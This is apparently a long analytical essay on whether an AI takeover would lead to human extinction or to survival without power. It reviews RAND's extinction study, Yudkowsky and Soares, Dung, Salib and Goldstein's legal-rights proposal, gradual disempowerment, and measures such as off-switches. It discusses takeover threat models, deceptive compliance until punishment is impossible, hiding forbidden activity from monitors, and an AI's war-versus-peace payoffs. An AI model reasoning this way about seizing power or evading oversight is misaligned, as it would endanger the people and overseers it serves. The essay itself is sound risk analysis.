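This argument moves from what the AI could do to what it would do, and then from deaths during the takeover to all the deaths that result. It needs one premise that the AI has a reason to choose a peaceful method, and another that it has a reason to let people live afterwards.

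Barnett thinks AIs would usually lose less by becoming rich and powerful lawfully than by starting a war, and that people too weak to threaten an AI would not be worth killing. He notes that Jeff Bezos has no need to rob a minimum-wage worker to protect his position. In the same discussion, a defender of the more pessimistic view replied that misaligned AIs might obey the law only while they gathered power and trust, and break it once nobody could punish them. Both could be right about the same AI at different times, in which case its peaceful rise would not show what it would do next.

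The Existential Risk Observatory gives a historical example of an easy conquest in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam in May 1940, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. That is about one death for every 8,000 inhabitants, not counting people who died elsewhere in the five days of fighting. The organisation adds that an AI might reduce resistance further by spreading false beliefs through the media, or by hacking banks and using the money to hire people.

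The occupation of the Netherlands shows why a count of deaths should not stop at the surrender. Over five years, the Germans and their collaborators murdered about 100,000 Jews from the Netherlands, and about 20,000 people died in the famine of the last winter. Most of the country's victims died after it had stopped fighting, and many died because the occupiers wanted them dead.

The gap could be much larger in an AI takeover. At the Rotterdam rate, a takeover would kill about a million of the world's eight billion people. Greenblatt gives a 15% chance that industrial expansion after a takeover would kill everyone. That amounts to 1.2 billion expected deaths, over a thousand times as many. An entirely peaceful takeover would prevent the million deaths without reducing the expected deaths from industrial expansion.

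The argument has a reasonable defence. An AI that takes power without a war leaves fewer angry, armed survivors, so it has less reason to kill people to protect its position. This removes or weakens one of Greenblatt's three causes of death. A slow, peaceful rise would also give people time to secure legal protections, though these would help later only if AIs continued to honour them.

A peaceful takeover might also be evidence that the AI cared about people. Suppose half of the AIs that could take over care a little about humans, and violent and peaceful methods have equal costs for all of them. If the AIs that care always choose the peaceful method and the others choose at random, AIs that care would carry out two thirds of peaceful takeovers. But if the peaceful method had clearly lower costs, every AI would choose it, and people would learn nothing about the AI's motives from having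 survived so far.

### Killing every human is very hard

1. It would be very hard for an AI to kill every human.
2. Human extinction caused by AI is therefore unlikely.
3. An AI takeover is therefore unlikely.

Here the argument switches between extinction and takeover. To connect them, one would have to assume that an AI can take power only by killing nearly everyone or by other means that are just as difficult.

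*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025, makes the most detailed case that extinction would be hard to achieve. The report comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist, led the team, which included an engineer and a mathematician.

#### What the RAND team tested

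Vermeer explains the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They examined nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. A global catastrophe or the collapse of society did not count as extinction.

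Vermeer argues that an AI could not kill everyone with nuclear weapons, even if it launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, because people are too numerous and too widely spread for the explosions to reach them all. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland.

Pathogens were harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to rebuild the species. Vermeer thinks someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it reached, but an AI would also have to find and kill communities that had isolated themselves. The report is more cautious. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the report at length, the team could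 neither determine whether this scenario was a likely extinction risk nor rule it out.

The team concluded that ordinary climate change would not cause extinction even if an AI accelerated it, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. Releasing a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the plastic the world makes in a year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The team considered this a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of its hypothesis, but was unsure what part AI would play.

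Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need all four of the things they identified to cause human extinction. These are much less necessary for taking power, and an AI that had won would already have some of them.

| What the AI needs to cause extinction | Does it need this to take over? | After a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| The objective of killing everyone | No, wanting power is enough | Necessary for deliberate extermination, but people could also die as a side effect |
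| Control of key physical systems | Yes, though it could work through the people who run them | The AI already has it |
| The ability to persuade people and hide its actions | Probably | Much less important, because nobody could stop the AI |
| The ability to keep running without human maintainers | No, if people continue to work for it | Necessary before the last workers die |

#### What follows about takeover

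Vermeer's conclusions in Scientific American are about extinction, and he doesn't argue that takeover is unlikely. He writes that someone could plausibly create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to. Other RAND researchers use a scenario in which an AI controls robots, drones, and water and power systems. In a separate paper, RAND warns that millions of robots might be one software update away from serving "AI-enabled adversaries". Anyone who cites the extinction report as evidence against takeover has to make their own argument for the connection.

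In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory accuses the RAND team of a critical mistake. It argues that conquerors rarely kill the whole population, and that an AI could gain control with far fewer deaths and then take as long as it liked to kill everyone who was left. A reader objected that this changes the question, since RAND had deliberately limited its study to methods that could kill everyone. The reader is right that the study answers the question it set. The organisation replied that an AI in control could order one part of the population to kill another, or have a few people build weapons on a false pretext.

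The reply points out a real limit of RAND's findings, since much of the difficulty Vermeer describes comes from human opposition. For example, an AI making dangerous gases would have to evade international monitoring, but after a takeover there might be no monitors left. RAND studied how an AI could kill everyone while humans still govern the world, so its findings are weak evidence about what an AI could do after taking over.

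The team found extinction implausible unless someone was deliberately trying to cause it, but this finding covers only the three scenarios the team examined. Industrial expansion after a takeover, Greenblatt's main route to extinction, would require no such intent. The team did consider some indirect dangers, noting that survivors of a collapse would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so humanity could die out even if enough people lived through the first catastrophe to rebuild.

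The strongest reason to infer anything about takeover from the RAND study is that extinction and takeover require some of the same capabilities. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, today's systems could not cause humanity to lose control. They would first have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, reaching real-world systems and resisting shutdown. RAND's list of required capabilities also includes concealment and access to physical systems, so evidence that an AI lacks them counts against both extinction and takeover. But evidence that people in remote places would survive a pandemic counts only against extinction, because an AI could hold effectively all power even if a few isolated villages survived.

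An AI's dependence on human workers separates the two outcomes further. If too many people died, the power stations and data centres that keep the AI running would probably shut down, which the RAND report treats as an obstacle to extinction. The same dependence would give an AI that wanted power a reason to keep people alive and working under its control.

Vermeer also uses the study to argue against halting AI development, because people value its benefits and extinction is highly uncertain. He supports safety research partly because it would also reduce AI harms that are less severe but more certain. But a takeover that most people survived could also be a reason to halt development, and the study cannot show how likely such a takeover is because it covers only complete extinction.

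## Where pessimistic arguments move from an easy victory to human extinction

Some pessimistic arguments make a similar jump in the opposite direction. In the shortest version, a superintelligent AI would defeat humanity while losing almost nothing, so everyone would die. That conclusion needs a further premise about what the AI wants, either that it has a reason to kill people or that it has a use for the things that keep them alive and no sufficient reason to leave those things alone.

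An easy victory makes a weak motive more dangerous. Suppose an AI would gain 3 units of value by killing everyone, would lose 5 units in the fight, and values human survival at 1 unit. It will leave people alone, because it would gain 3 and lose 6. If it becomes so powerful that it would lose nothing in the fight, it gains 3 and loses only 1, so it kills them. But if people's deaths brought it no gain, it would spare them however easily it could win. Pessimists therefore need to show that what the AI would gain from people's deaths, or from taking what they live on, would outweigh any value it placed on their lives.

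### "We are dead either way"

Salib and Goldstein make this remark about high-power AIs while discussing whether legal rights for AIs would make people safer. They argue that rights would give such an AI no incentive to cooperate, because it could win without risk and would gain nothing from trade. Their argument would work just as well if they had written "at the AI's mercy either way" instead.

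Earlier in the article, they are more careful, writing that high-power AIs may not need anything from humans or face any risk in trying to "disempower or destroy us". These conditions would remove reasons for restraint without giving the AIs a reason to attack. Most people need nothing from the pigeons in a park and have nothing to fear from them, but don't try to kill them.

The model does contain two reasons for an AI to attack. It might attack to stop humans from shutting it down, but this reason fades as the AI becomes too powerful for anyone to shut down. It might also attack to take the resources that people would otherwise use. Salib and Goldstein rely on this second reason when they write that a sufficiently powerful AI would do best by "squashing the useless humans" and using their resources.

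If people are useless to the AI, it loses no valuable labour when they die, but that doesn't give it a reason to kill them. If it wants their resources, it has a motive to rob them, though an AI that already had everything it could use would not. Whether people survive being robbed depends on what the AI takes. Most people could live without advanced chip factories, but most would probably starve if the AI took the world's farmland or its power stations.

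Salib and Goldstein come closest to the missing premise when they discuss an AI that is short of something people need, such as energy. They say keeping humans alive would then be "more trouble than it was worth". This is true if the AI values people only for their labour. But misalignment can be partial, and the goals an AI shares with its owner could include keeping people alive. They would need a separate argument that a high-power AI places no value on human life, or too little to matter.

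The model doesn't show whether an AI that could win easily would destroy humanity or only disempower it, because its "attack" move covers both. Salib and Goldstein expect attackers to be as aggressive as possible, since an opponent who survives could regroup and strike back. In a footnote, they accept that someone could challenge this if one side had no credible way to launch a devastating counterattack. Humans facing a high-power AI would be in that position. So their reason for expecting the most destructive attacks is weakest for high-power AIs, which they say would leave us dead, and strongest for moderate-power AIs.

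They also describe a moderate-power AI that uses its legal rights to become a high-power one and then attacks. Humans would have "no hope of victory and no chance to learn from their mistake". This description would fit even if everyone survived, because people who had permanently lost power could not correct the decision that led to the loss.

### The two cases in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

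The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, omits the steps between building a superintelligence and everyone's death. The book argues for those steps, covering motive and ability in separate chapters.

Chapter 5, "Its Favorite Things", covers what an AI would want. According to the book's online *Resources for Chapter 5*, the chapter discusses what motive an AI would have for wiping people out, whether it would value them as trading partners, and why it wouldn't leave them alone in such a big universe. Chapter 6, "We'd Lose", argues that AI would win. The questions listed in *Resources for Chapter 6* include how an AI could threaten anyone from inside a computer and whether it would need a long time to develop decisive technology. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore don't rely on the claim that humans would lose to infer that humans would die.

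The online material for Chapter 5 relies heavily on the claims that humans aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem and that an AI is unlikely to care about humans even a little. Soares adds the remaining step in an interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking, saying that if AIs don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect."

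Put together, the argument looks like this:

1. A superintelligent AI would win a conflict with humanity.
2. It would want to use the resources that people need to live.
3. Keeping people alive would not be an efficient way to get anything else it wanted.
4. It would not care about people for their own sake, even slightly.
5. It would therefore use those resources, and everyone would die.

The claim that victory would be easy supports only the first premise. Christiano, for example, disputes the fourth premise without having to deny that a superintelligence could win.

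#### Why trade might not save people

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky defends the third premise. He compares people who hope to buy sunlight from an AI to someone who hopes to get $77 from Bernard Arnault by selling him an Oreo. Arnault would pay that much, he argues, only if he valued the cookie at more than $77 and also had no way to buy one for less.

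*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* discusses a related passage from the same essay. Yudkowsky writes there that comparative advantage did not guarantee that horses would escape the glue factory once cars arrived. It also did not guarantee that Europeans would profit more by trading with Native Americans than by taking their land, because the land could be worth more than the labour of the people living on it.

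Suppose a family's work is worth $100 a day to an AI, but a solar farm on the family's land would be worth $1,000 a day. If the family keeps the land, the AI gains more by trading with them than by ignoring them, but it would gain even more by taking the land. Comparative advantage explains why the AI would gain from the family's work, but not why it would let them keep the land.

This is a good reason to doubt that trade would protect people, but weaker evidence that nobody would survive. Native Americans lost most of their land and very many died, but their peoples still exist, as do horses. Each outcome depended on how much the stronger side wanted and whether it had other reasons for restraint. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to want far more than settlers did and to have no such reasons, so the argument again depends on the second and fourth premises.

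#### Their answer to people who expect survivors

Many critics think an AI would care about people at least slightly. In reply, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that picks up millions of preferences during training. One is for "free people getting what they want", and the AI is willing to spend a millionth or a billionth of the universe on it.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this would happen. They think the human ability to care a little about almost any idea is a quirk, perhaps a result of peer pressure and tribal ancestry. Even if a young AI had such a preference, they mostly expect it to disappear once the AI began to reflect on and change itself. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, they also reject the hope that an AI would keep people because they are interesting. A chess program wins without feeling determined, and an AI could likewise learn about the world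 without feeling curious. If it did value fascination, it could probably find better sources of it than humans.

They add that an AI could care about people getting what they want and still interpret the phrase badly. They give seven examples:

- The AI grants every wish, so humanity dies the first time someone wishes for its destruction.
- It keeps people apart so that they can't kill each other, and most of them ruin their lives with foolish wishes.
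- It builds people a small world and satisfies their spite as well as their love.
- It holds humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years.
- It lets humanity change, but steers the changes towards its own strange preferences.
- It counts nearly all living things as people and builds a paradise for nematodes, a kind of tiny worm.
- It copies people's brains into a simulation, where the first to master the system become dictators forever.

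Only the first example clearly ends with everyone dead. The fate of humans in the nematode example is unstated, and people would disagree about whether the digital copies count as survivors. In the other four, people live on in conditions that range from stifling to horrible.

The examples are therefore much better evidence that a slight preference wouldn't give people a good future than that it wouldn't keep them alive. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people will flourish only if the AI wants flourishing people in particular, but survival requires a less specific preference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI could care slightly about humans in 100 equally likely ways, and that one leads to a wonderful future while 60 leave people alive in some condition. Yudkowsky and Soares would be right that few of these ways lead to a wonderful future, but most AIs that cared slightly would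 not cause extinction.

Yudkowsky and Soares say the seven examples are not predictions. They expect that an AI would never start down this path, so their case for extinction rests mainly on the claim that it won't care about people at all. The examples instead support the conclusion that people who survived might have little reason to be glad they did.

### Dung's argument for disempowerment

The philosopher Leonard Dung reaches a more cautious conclusion in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*. He argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, and he defends four premises:

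1. It is practically possible to build AI that could disempower humanity by 2100. Dung's evidence is how capable AI already is and how fast it is improving.
2. If people can build such AI, they will, because of the incentives they face and the difficulty of coordinating to stop.
3. Some of this AI will be misaligned, because alignment looks technically hard and many different developers may build powerful systems.
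4. The misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity, because doing so helps with a wide range of goals.

An AI that is able to disempower humanity and tries to do so will, Dung concludes, succeed.

Dung's summary gives human extinction as an example of disempowerment. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic asked him to separate two meanings of the word. Dung agreed that he could have been clearer and said he mainly meant perpetual oppression or extinction. He added that someone who expected AIs to compromise with humans rather than wipe them out could think disempowerment in the critic's other sense much more likely than in his own.

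Dung's fourth premise doesn't establish whether humans would be oppressed or go extinct. Disempowering people helps an AI because they can no longer shut it down or compete with it for resources, but it could achieve both by ruling them securely and rationing what they use. Reaching extinction requires an extra premise. It might be that killing people would take fewer resources than ruling them and the AI would have no reason to spend the extra resources, or that its industry would make the Earth uninhabitable and it would do nothing to save them.

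The third premise doesn't fill the gap, because partial misalignment is enough to make it true. An AI might want every living person to be safe and comfortable, but also want to devote all other galaxies to a project that humans would reject. It would have a reason to take control permanently and an equally clear reason to keep everyone alive. All four of Dung's premises could be true of this AI.

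Dung makes a similar point in the discussion, where the critic had objected that his fourth premise proves too much and gave humans as a counterexample. Dung replied by imagining a powerful, unified human agent that was completely indifferent to other people's freedom and welfare. He thought such an agent would plausibly try to seize control, and that the outcome for everyone else would often be terrible, with extinction as one possibility. If the agent cared a little, or was several agents that couldn't coordinate, he thought its behaviour would be hard to predict. Complete indifference is a much stronger assumption than the misalignment in his third premise.

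The extra premise can greatly change the result. Suppose someone gives each of the four premises an 80% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are true. The chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If a quarter of disempowerments ended in extinction, which is close to Greenblatt's estimate for AI takeovers, the chance of extinction by this route would be about 10%. Quoting the 41% as the probability of extinction would overstate it by a factor of four.

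Another participant in the discussion suggested a way people could lose everything after making peace with AIs. People would consume a lot and produce little, so society would have little incentive to protect them. AIs could take their property gradually through fraud and blackmail, or all at once. The participant pointed out that societies have often killed or dispossessed groups in this position, such as landlords after communist takeovers.

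Communist governments took the land of landlords as a class but killed only some of them, and many of the rest found other work. In an economy run by AIs, people might have no other work to find, and losing their property could kill them if nobody chose to support them. So dispossession could more plausibly lead to extinction for humans under AI than for landlords, but only if the AIs did not want to provide food and shelter.

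### Rejecting the whole risk because extinction seems unlikely

Even if AI probably wouldn't kill everyone, it would also be a mistake to conclude that there is little to worry about. If Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong about what a superintelligence would want, that doesn't weaken their case that humans would lose to it. Dung's argument doesn't depend on extinction.

The same is true of *AI could defeat all of us combined*, a post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes. Karnofsky argues that advanced AI could defeat all of humanity if it had that goal, and treats whether it would as a separate question. He describes the threat as AIs "disempowering humans entirely", which would lead to a future with little connection to anything humans value, so evidence that some people would survive doesn't refute him.

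Survey results can also hide the difference. Salib and Goldstein cite a 2023 survey in which thousands of AI researchers estimated the chance that humans would lose control of advanced AI, causing extinction or a similarly bad outcome, at about 19%. The figure doesn't separate extinction from the other outcomes, so it isn't an estimate of extinction risk alone, and a reader who thinks extinction nearly impossible still can't dismiss all of it.

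A takeover that leaves survivors could still kill more people than any war in history. Greenblatt estimates that such takeovers would kill around 35% of people on average, or about 2.8 billion in a world of eight billion.

#### Would losing control be a catastrophe if people lived?

Pessimists have another reply that doesn't depend on anyone dying. Yudkowsky and Soares write that it would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale if humanity kept only a millionth or a billionth of the universe, confined to a "terrarium" when it could have filled the stars with "love and laughter and life". They set this argument aside because they think even the terrarium is unlikely.

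*Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* expresses the hope that humanity will explore new worlds and transform itself, and says it would be a betrayal to create machines that think and feel only to enslave them. These pessimists don't object simply to nonhuman minds, and they could presumably welcome a future shared with AIs, as long as it contained things worth caring about.

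How bad the terrarium would be depends partly on how much someone values the distant future. A person who cares mainly about people alive today might accept a safe, comfortable life under AI rule, especially if AI cured diseases. Someone who cares about everything humanity could become over billions of years might see keeping a billionth of the universe as only slightly better than keeping nothing.

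Dung's critic also questioned how much control there is to lose. He argued that civilisation has never had much central control over its values, and that cultural change would carry those values far from ours even if AIs were aligned. Another participant answered that groups in power could become immortal once digital minds were possible, which might fix their values in place. The critic doubted that any group would keep the same values and amount of power for so long.

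The critic is right that nobody steers civilisation as a whole, but people today can still overthrow a government, repeal a law or defend their homes. After a takeover, they would have lost these powers too. Even if the AI treated them well at first, they could not stop it from later taking the land or energy that kept them alive.

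## What the distinction changes for survival, disempowerment and protective measures

The chance that humanity dies out through an AI takeover is the product of two probabilities:

P(extinction by takeover) = P(takeover) × P(extinction given takeover).

How much an AI would lose by fighting mainly affects the chance of a takeover, because an AI that would lose little has less reason to hold back. The chance of extinction given a takeover depends mainly on whether the AI needs to kill people to win and on what it wants afterwards. As AIs improve, takeover could become more likely and extinction given a takeover less likely, since a stronger AI can attack more safely but may also have less need to kill.

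Some invented figures show what could happen:

| | Weaker AIs | Stronger AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of takeover | 10% | 30% |
| Chance of extinction, given takeover | 50% | 20% |
| Chance of extinction by takeover | 5% | 6% |
| Chance of takeover with human survivors | 5% | 24% |
| Chance of no takeover | 90% | 70% |

Takeovers become much less deadly in this example, but extinction becomes slightly more likely because there are three times as many takeovers. To keep the chance of extinction at 5%, the share of takeovers that kill everyone would have to fall to one in six. The biggest change is in the chance that people survive without power, which rises almost fivefold, though someone who looked only at extinction risk would hardly notice this.

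### Kinds of disempowerment

People who survive an AI takeover could live in very different conditions. In the discussion of *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Barnett says that Dung's use of "disempowerment" covers both a world where humans receive less than 1% of all income but live well and one where AIs keep them in permanent poverty and oppression. Barnett considers the first world acceptable and more or less what will happen by default. He thinks the second would be much worse and is less likely. He objects that someone can argue that one or the other will happen and then treat the result as bad, when only the second clearly is.

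Bales shows that people could lose power in one sense and keep it in another. An AI might control human labour by becoming rich and hiring people, and protect itself by denying them a few dangerous technologies, much as governments already do. People could still build decent lives. In another scenario, humans keep most of the Earth's resources while AIs take the rest of the Milky Way. This could happen because the AIs care slightly about people, or because humans have weapons that would survive an attack and make the Earth too dangerous to seize. Bales leaves open whether to call this disempowerment. It may not be a takeover in Greenblatt's sense, because humans who can deter the AIs still have some power.

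| Condition | What people keep | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| A tiny share of income in a very rich world | Comfort and freedom in daily life | Most influence over the economy |
| The Earth for humans, the galaxy for AIs | Self-government at home | Any say in what happens elsewhere |
| Confinement in shelters | Their lives | The natural world and most choices |
| Permanent poverty and oppression | Bare survival | Safety, comfort and freedom |

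*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that people can lose it at one level and keep it at another. A family in the comfortable world could still choose where to live and how to raise its children, but could not stop AIs from building on the Moon. A family in a shelter might control little beyond its own conversations.

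How long disempowerment lasts also matters. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, count disempowerment as permanent only if humanity has lost both its influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic way to regain it. People who live in luxury but can never change the arrangement meet this definition, while people who delegate many decisions to AIs but can still replace them don't.

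Bales thinks the more radical forms of disempowerment need strong assumptions. An AI has most reason to rule people directly if it is strong enough to overpower them but still needs their labour or fears their resistance. A much stronger AI might have no reason to rule them, though it could still ruin them by taking everything they live on. That would require goals that cover vast scales and long periods and that no amount of resources can satisfy. Bales considers the existing arguments for expecting such AIs speculative.

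(Some researchers use the word for something much smaller. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies "situational disempowerment" among users of AI assistants, which includes having false beliefs about reality. The study found assistants writing complete scripts for personal decisions, which users then seemed to follow word for word. This is a reason to worry about those users, but it isn't evidence that AIs are about to seize power.)

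### Losing control without a conflict

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humans could lose control without an attack, a sudden jump in AI capability or a coordinated bid for power. They say economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought. A government that needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative, even if its leaders care little about them.

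Cheap AI labour would weaken both protections, in roughly these steps:

1. Companies that hand decisions to AIs outcompete companies that insist on human oversight.
2. Money that now goes to workers, about 60% of American output, goes to the owners of AIs or to AIs themselves.
3. People have less to spend, so businesses have less reason to make what people want.
4. Governments raise their revenue from AI profits and no longer depend on their citizens' work.
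5. Companies use their new wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which makes the process harder to reverse.

People might not feel the danger early on. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise at first, then collapse before AI has automated every task.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but control a shrinking part of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs. AIs might outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials until food became unaffordable. The researchers think this could plausibly end in extinction, even if nobody fought a war or wanted anyone dead.

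This route does not depend on c_A, because an AI that never fights has no conflict costs. The chance of takeover also excludes it if AIs gain their power through trades that they largely honour. The total risk of extinction from AI therefore needs another term for gradual loss of control. In the invented example, the stronger AIs might also bring a 20% chance of gradual loss of control without a takeover. If a tenth of those cases ended in extinction, the total chance of extinction would rise from 6% to 8%, and the chance of survival without power would rise from 24% to 42%.

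*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that handing decisions to AIs need not be bad, because humans are often selfish and incompetent, and aligned AIs might give people more effective control over their circumstances. It also asks why people couldn't deal with the problems as they appeared.

Kulveit and colleagues agree that some delegation could make people richer, but they deny that aligning each AI with its designers' intentions would be enough. An AI that faithfully serves a company will help that company replace its workers. Waiting for problems to appear is also risky, because people may lose their means of responding along with their jobs. A strike, for example, has little force if AIs can do the strikers' work. The objection is stronger if people use AIs to improve their laws and institutions while governments still need people's support.

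### How much survival without power is worth

Barnett's comfortable world is close to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Unlike Barnett, they think relative disempowerment would be an enormous loss of human potential even if living standards never fell, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards its chosen ends. Dung takes a middle position in his reply to Barnett, accepting that comfort and oppression differ ethically but considering both outcomes very significant.

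Bales suggests that the answer depends partly on what the AIs do with their power. Flourishing AI civilisations across the galaxy might be valuable in themselves, unlike factories making something worthless. The answer also depends on whether we are morally required to devote as many resources as possible to good ends. If we are, humans who keep only the Earth have lost nearly everything that matters. Bales adds that AIs with moral status might be entitled to most of the influence once they existed, but that this would not be a reason to create them.

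A simple scale shows how such judgements affect a comparison of risks. Let w be the value of survival without power, where 1 is as good as keeping power and 0 is as bad as extinction. (Survival in torment would be below 0.) The expected loss is then

P(extinction) + (1 − w) × P(survival without power).

If we leave out the added risk of gradual loss, the rise of stronger AIs in the invented example raises the expected loss from 5% to 6% if w is 1, from 7.5% to 18% if w is 0.5, and from 10% to 30% if w is 0. All three people should dislike the change, but to very different degrees.

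They could even agree on every probability and still disagree about whether the change was bad. If only 10% of the stronger AIs' takeovers killed everyone, the chance of extinction would fall from 5% to 3%, while the chance of survival without power would rise from 5% to 27%. Anyone who set w above about 0.91 would prefer the world with stronger AIs, and anyone who set it lower would prefer the one with weaker AIs.

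### How surveys word the outcome

Salib and Goldstein cite a figure of about 19% from a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The survey asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" as a single outcome. The median answer was 5% when respondents were asked about future AI advances causing that outcome. When they were asked about human inability to control advanced AI causing it, the median was 10% and the mean was about 19%.

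An inability to control AI is only one way AI advances could cause such an outcome, so it should not be more likely than all the ways together. Different groups of researchers answered the two versions, so the gap doesn't mean that anyone contradicted themselves, but it does suggest that the answers depend heavily on wording.

Researchers with identical forecasts can also give very different answers, depending on what they count as "similarly permanent and severe." Two researchers might both expect a 2% chance of extinction and an 18% chance that people live comfortably without power. If only one of them thinks comfortable powerlessness is as severe as extinction, that researcher should answer 20% and the other 2%.

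We also can't calculate the chance of extinction by multiplying the survey's result by Greenblatt's estimate that a quarter of takeovers would kill everyone. The survey's outcome excludes any takeover that a respondent considers less severe, and it may include gradual losses of control. A more useful survey would have separate questions about takeover, extinction, the share of people who die and how the survivors live.

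### What protective measures change

Some measures against AI takeover make an attack less attractive to the AI, some make peace more attractive, and others reduce the number of people who die.

#### An off-switch and a threat to chip production

A global off-switch would be a set of linked procedures around the world for shutting down every copy of a dangerous AI. Salib and Goldstein report doubts that anyone could build one that always worked, but they think an unreliable one could still deter an attack. It would do so mainly by reducing the AI's chance of winning. An AI with a 90% chance of victory and a conflict cost of 0.02 expects 0.88 from war. If a switch would stop it 30% of the time, its chance of victory falls to 63% and its expected value from war falls to 0.61.

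The emergency system to cripple advanced chip production would reduce what the AI gained from winning. If it wiped out a fifth of that value, war would be worth 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.02 = 0.70 to the same AI. Salib and Goldstein compare this to the Cold War, when each side protected enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after any attack.

The threat works only as long as the AI needs those factories. It would do little to deter an AI with a large hidden stock of chips, or with robots that could quickly rebuild the factories. Salib and Goldstein accept that humans would have to keep improving their defences as AIs became more capable.

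#### Private-law rights

Salib and Goldstein's main proposal is to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI with these rights could gain from trade, and it would lose those gains if it attacked.

They argue that a simple promise not to switch AIs off would be much less effective. Such a promise helps the AI only at humans' expense, so humans would be tempted to break it later, and the AI would know this. A contract not to destroy each other would be no better, because nobody would be left to sue if one side broke it. Their proposal relies on billions of ordinary exchanges, such as computing power for a cancer treatment, that benefit both sides and are small enough for courts to enforce. In their model, these gains turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, which stays peaceful if each side trusts the other. They recommend granting the rights early, while AIs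 are still too weak to demand anything, because giving up some power over them at that point would be better evidence of peaceful intentions than words.

Rights could also make matters worse by giving an AI time and money to grow stronger. Salib and Goldstein think this requires that the AI starts with moderate power, that its rights help it become more powerful, and that it ends up so powerful that it has nothing to lose by attacking and nothing to gain from trade. In their model, a moderate-power AI without rights is almost certain to attack. If that attack would succeed 30% of the time, rights reduce the chance of takeover as long as the AI has less than a 30% chance of later becoming unbeatable and attacking. Rights would also prevent many failed attacks, which could still kill large numbers of people.

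Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to AIs' rights to keep AIs from becoming unbeatable. For example, the law could forbid AIs to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve themselves without human oversight. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped the AI gain power, since the violation might not have harmed anyone yet. They also advise against giving AIs rights to reproduce, improve themselves or keep their activities private.

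Barnett adds in *Consider granting AIs freedom* that AIs with legal rights would have less reason to hide goals that humans didn't share. Byrnes replies that an AI will look for ways around any rules that keep it from getting what it wants. An AI that may own property but not release pandemics has no need to hide its savings, but it might still hide a laboratory where it makes pathogens. Rights may reduce deception about what they permit, but people would still need to watch for deception about what remains forbidden.

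Legal rights could also speed up gradual disempowerment. AIs that owned property could lawfully acquire more and more of the economy, and Kulveit and colleagues mention self-owning AIs as one way humans could lose power. So even if legal rights made a violent takeover less likely, they could make a peaceful loss of control more likely. Limits on political spending by AIs would help, but they would not stop AIs from outbidding people for land and energy.

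#### Concern for humans

Training AIs to care about people would mainly reduce the chance of extinction after a takeover. In Redwood Research's notes, the chance that an AI would care at least slightly about people is 85%. If that concern failed to protect people from industrial expansion a fifth of the time, raising the 85% to 95% would increase the chance that it protected them from 68% to 76%.

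Only a strong concern for human survival would do much to stop an AI from killing people to win. It might also prevent some takeovers, because the AI would count human deaths among its own losses. But it would not prevent all of them, since such an AI might take control to protect people from each other.

#### Defences against pandemics

Better vaccines, air filters and disease monitoring would protect people no matter who released a pathogen. They would save lives in both failed and successful takeover attempts. Greenblatt notes that measures could reduce deaths from failed attempts even if they didn't prevent an eventual takeover.

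These defences could also make a takeover less likely. If a weak AI was counting on a pandemic to improve its chances, good defences would remove most of that advantage. The AI might then not attack, or it might choose another weapon. But vaccines and air filters would not protect people from an AI whose industry was destroying their habitat.

| Measure | What it mainly changes | Effect on the chance of takeover | Effect on deaths if a takeover happens |
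|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect off-switch | The AI's risk of defeat | Lower | Could rise if the AI kills those who might use it |
| Threat to chip production | What the AI gains by winning | Lower while the AI needs the factories | Could rise for the same reason |
| Private-law rights | What the AI gains from peace | Lower unless the AI grows too powerful to need peace | Uncertain, because a later attack would come from a stronger AI |
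| Some concern for humans | The AI's motives after victory | Little change unless the concern is strong | Lower, especially during industrial expansion |
| Pandemic defences | The harm that one kind of weapon can do | Somewhat lower for AIs that would need that weapon | Lower during the takeover, with little effect afterwards |

### Why deterrence can make a takeover deadlier

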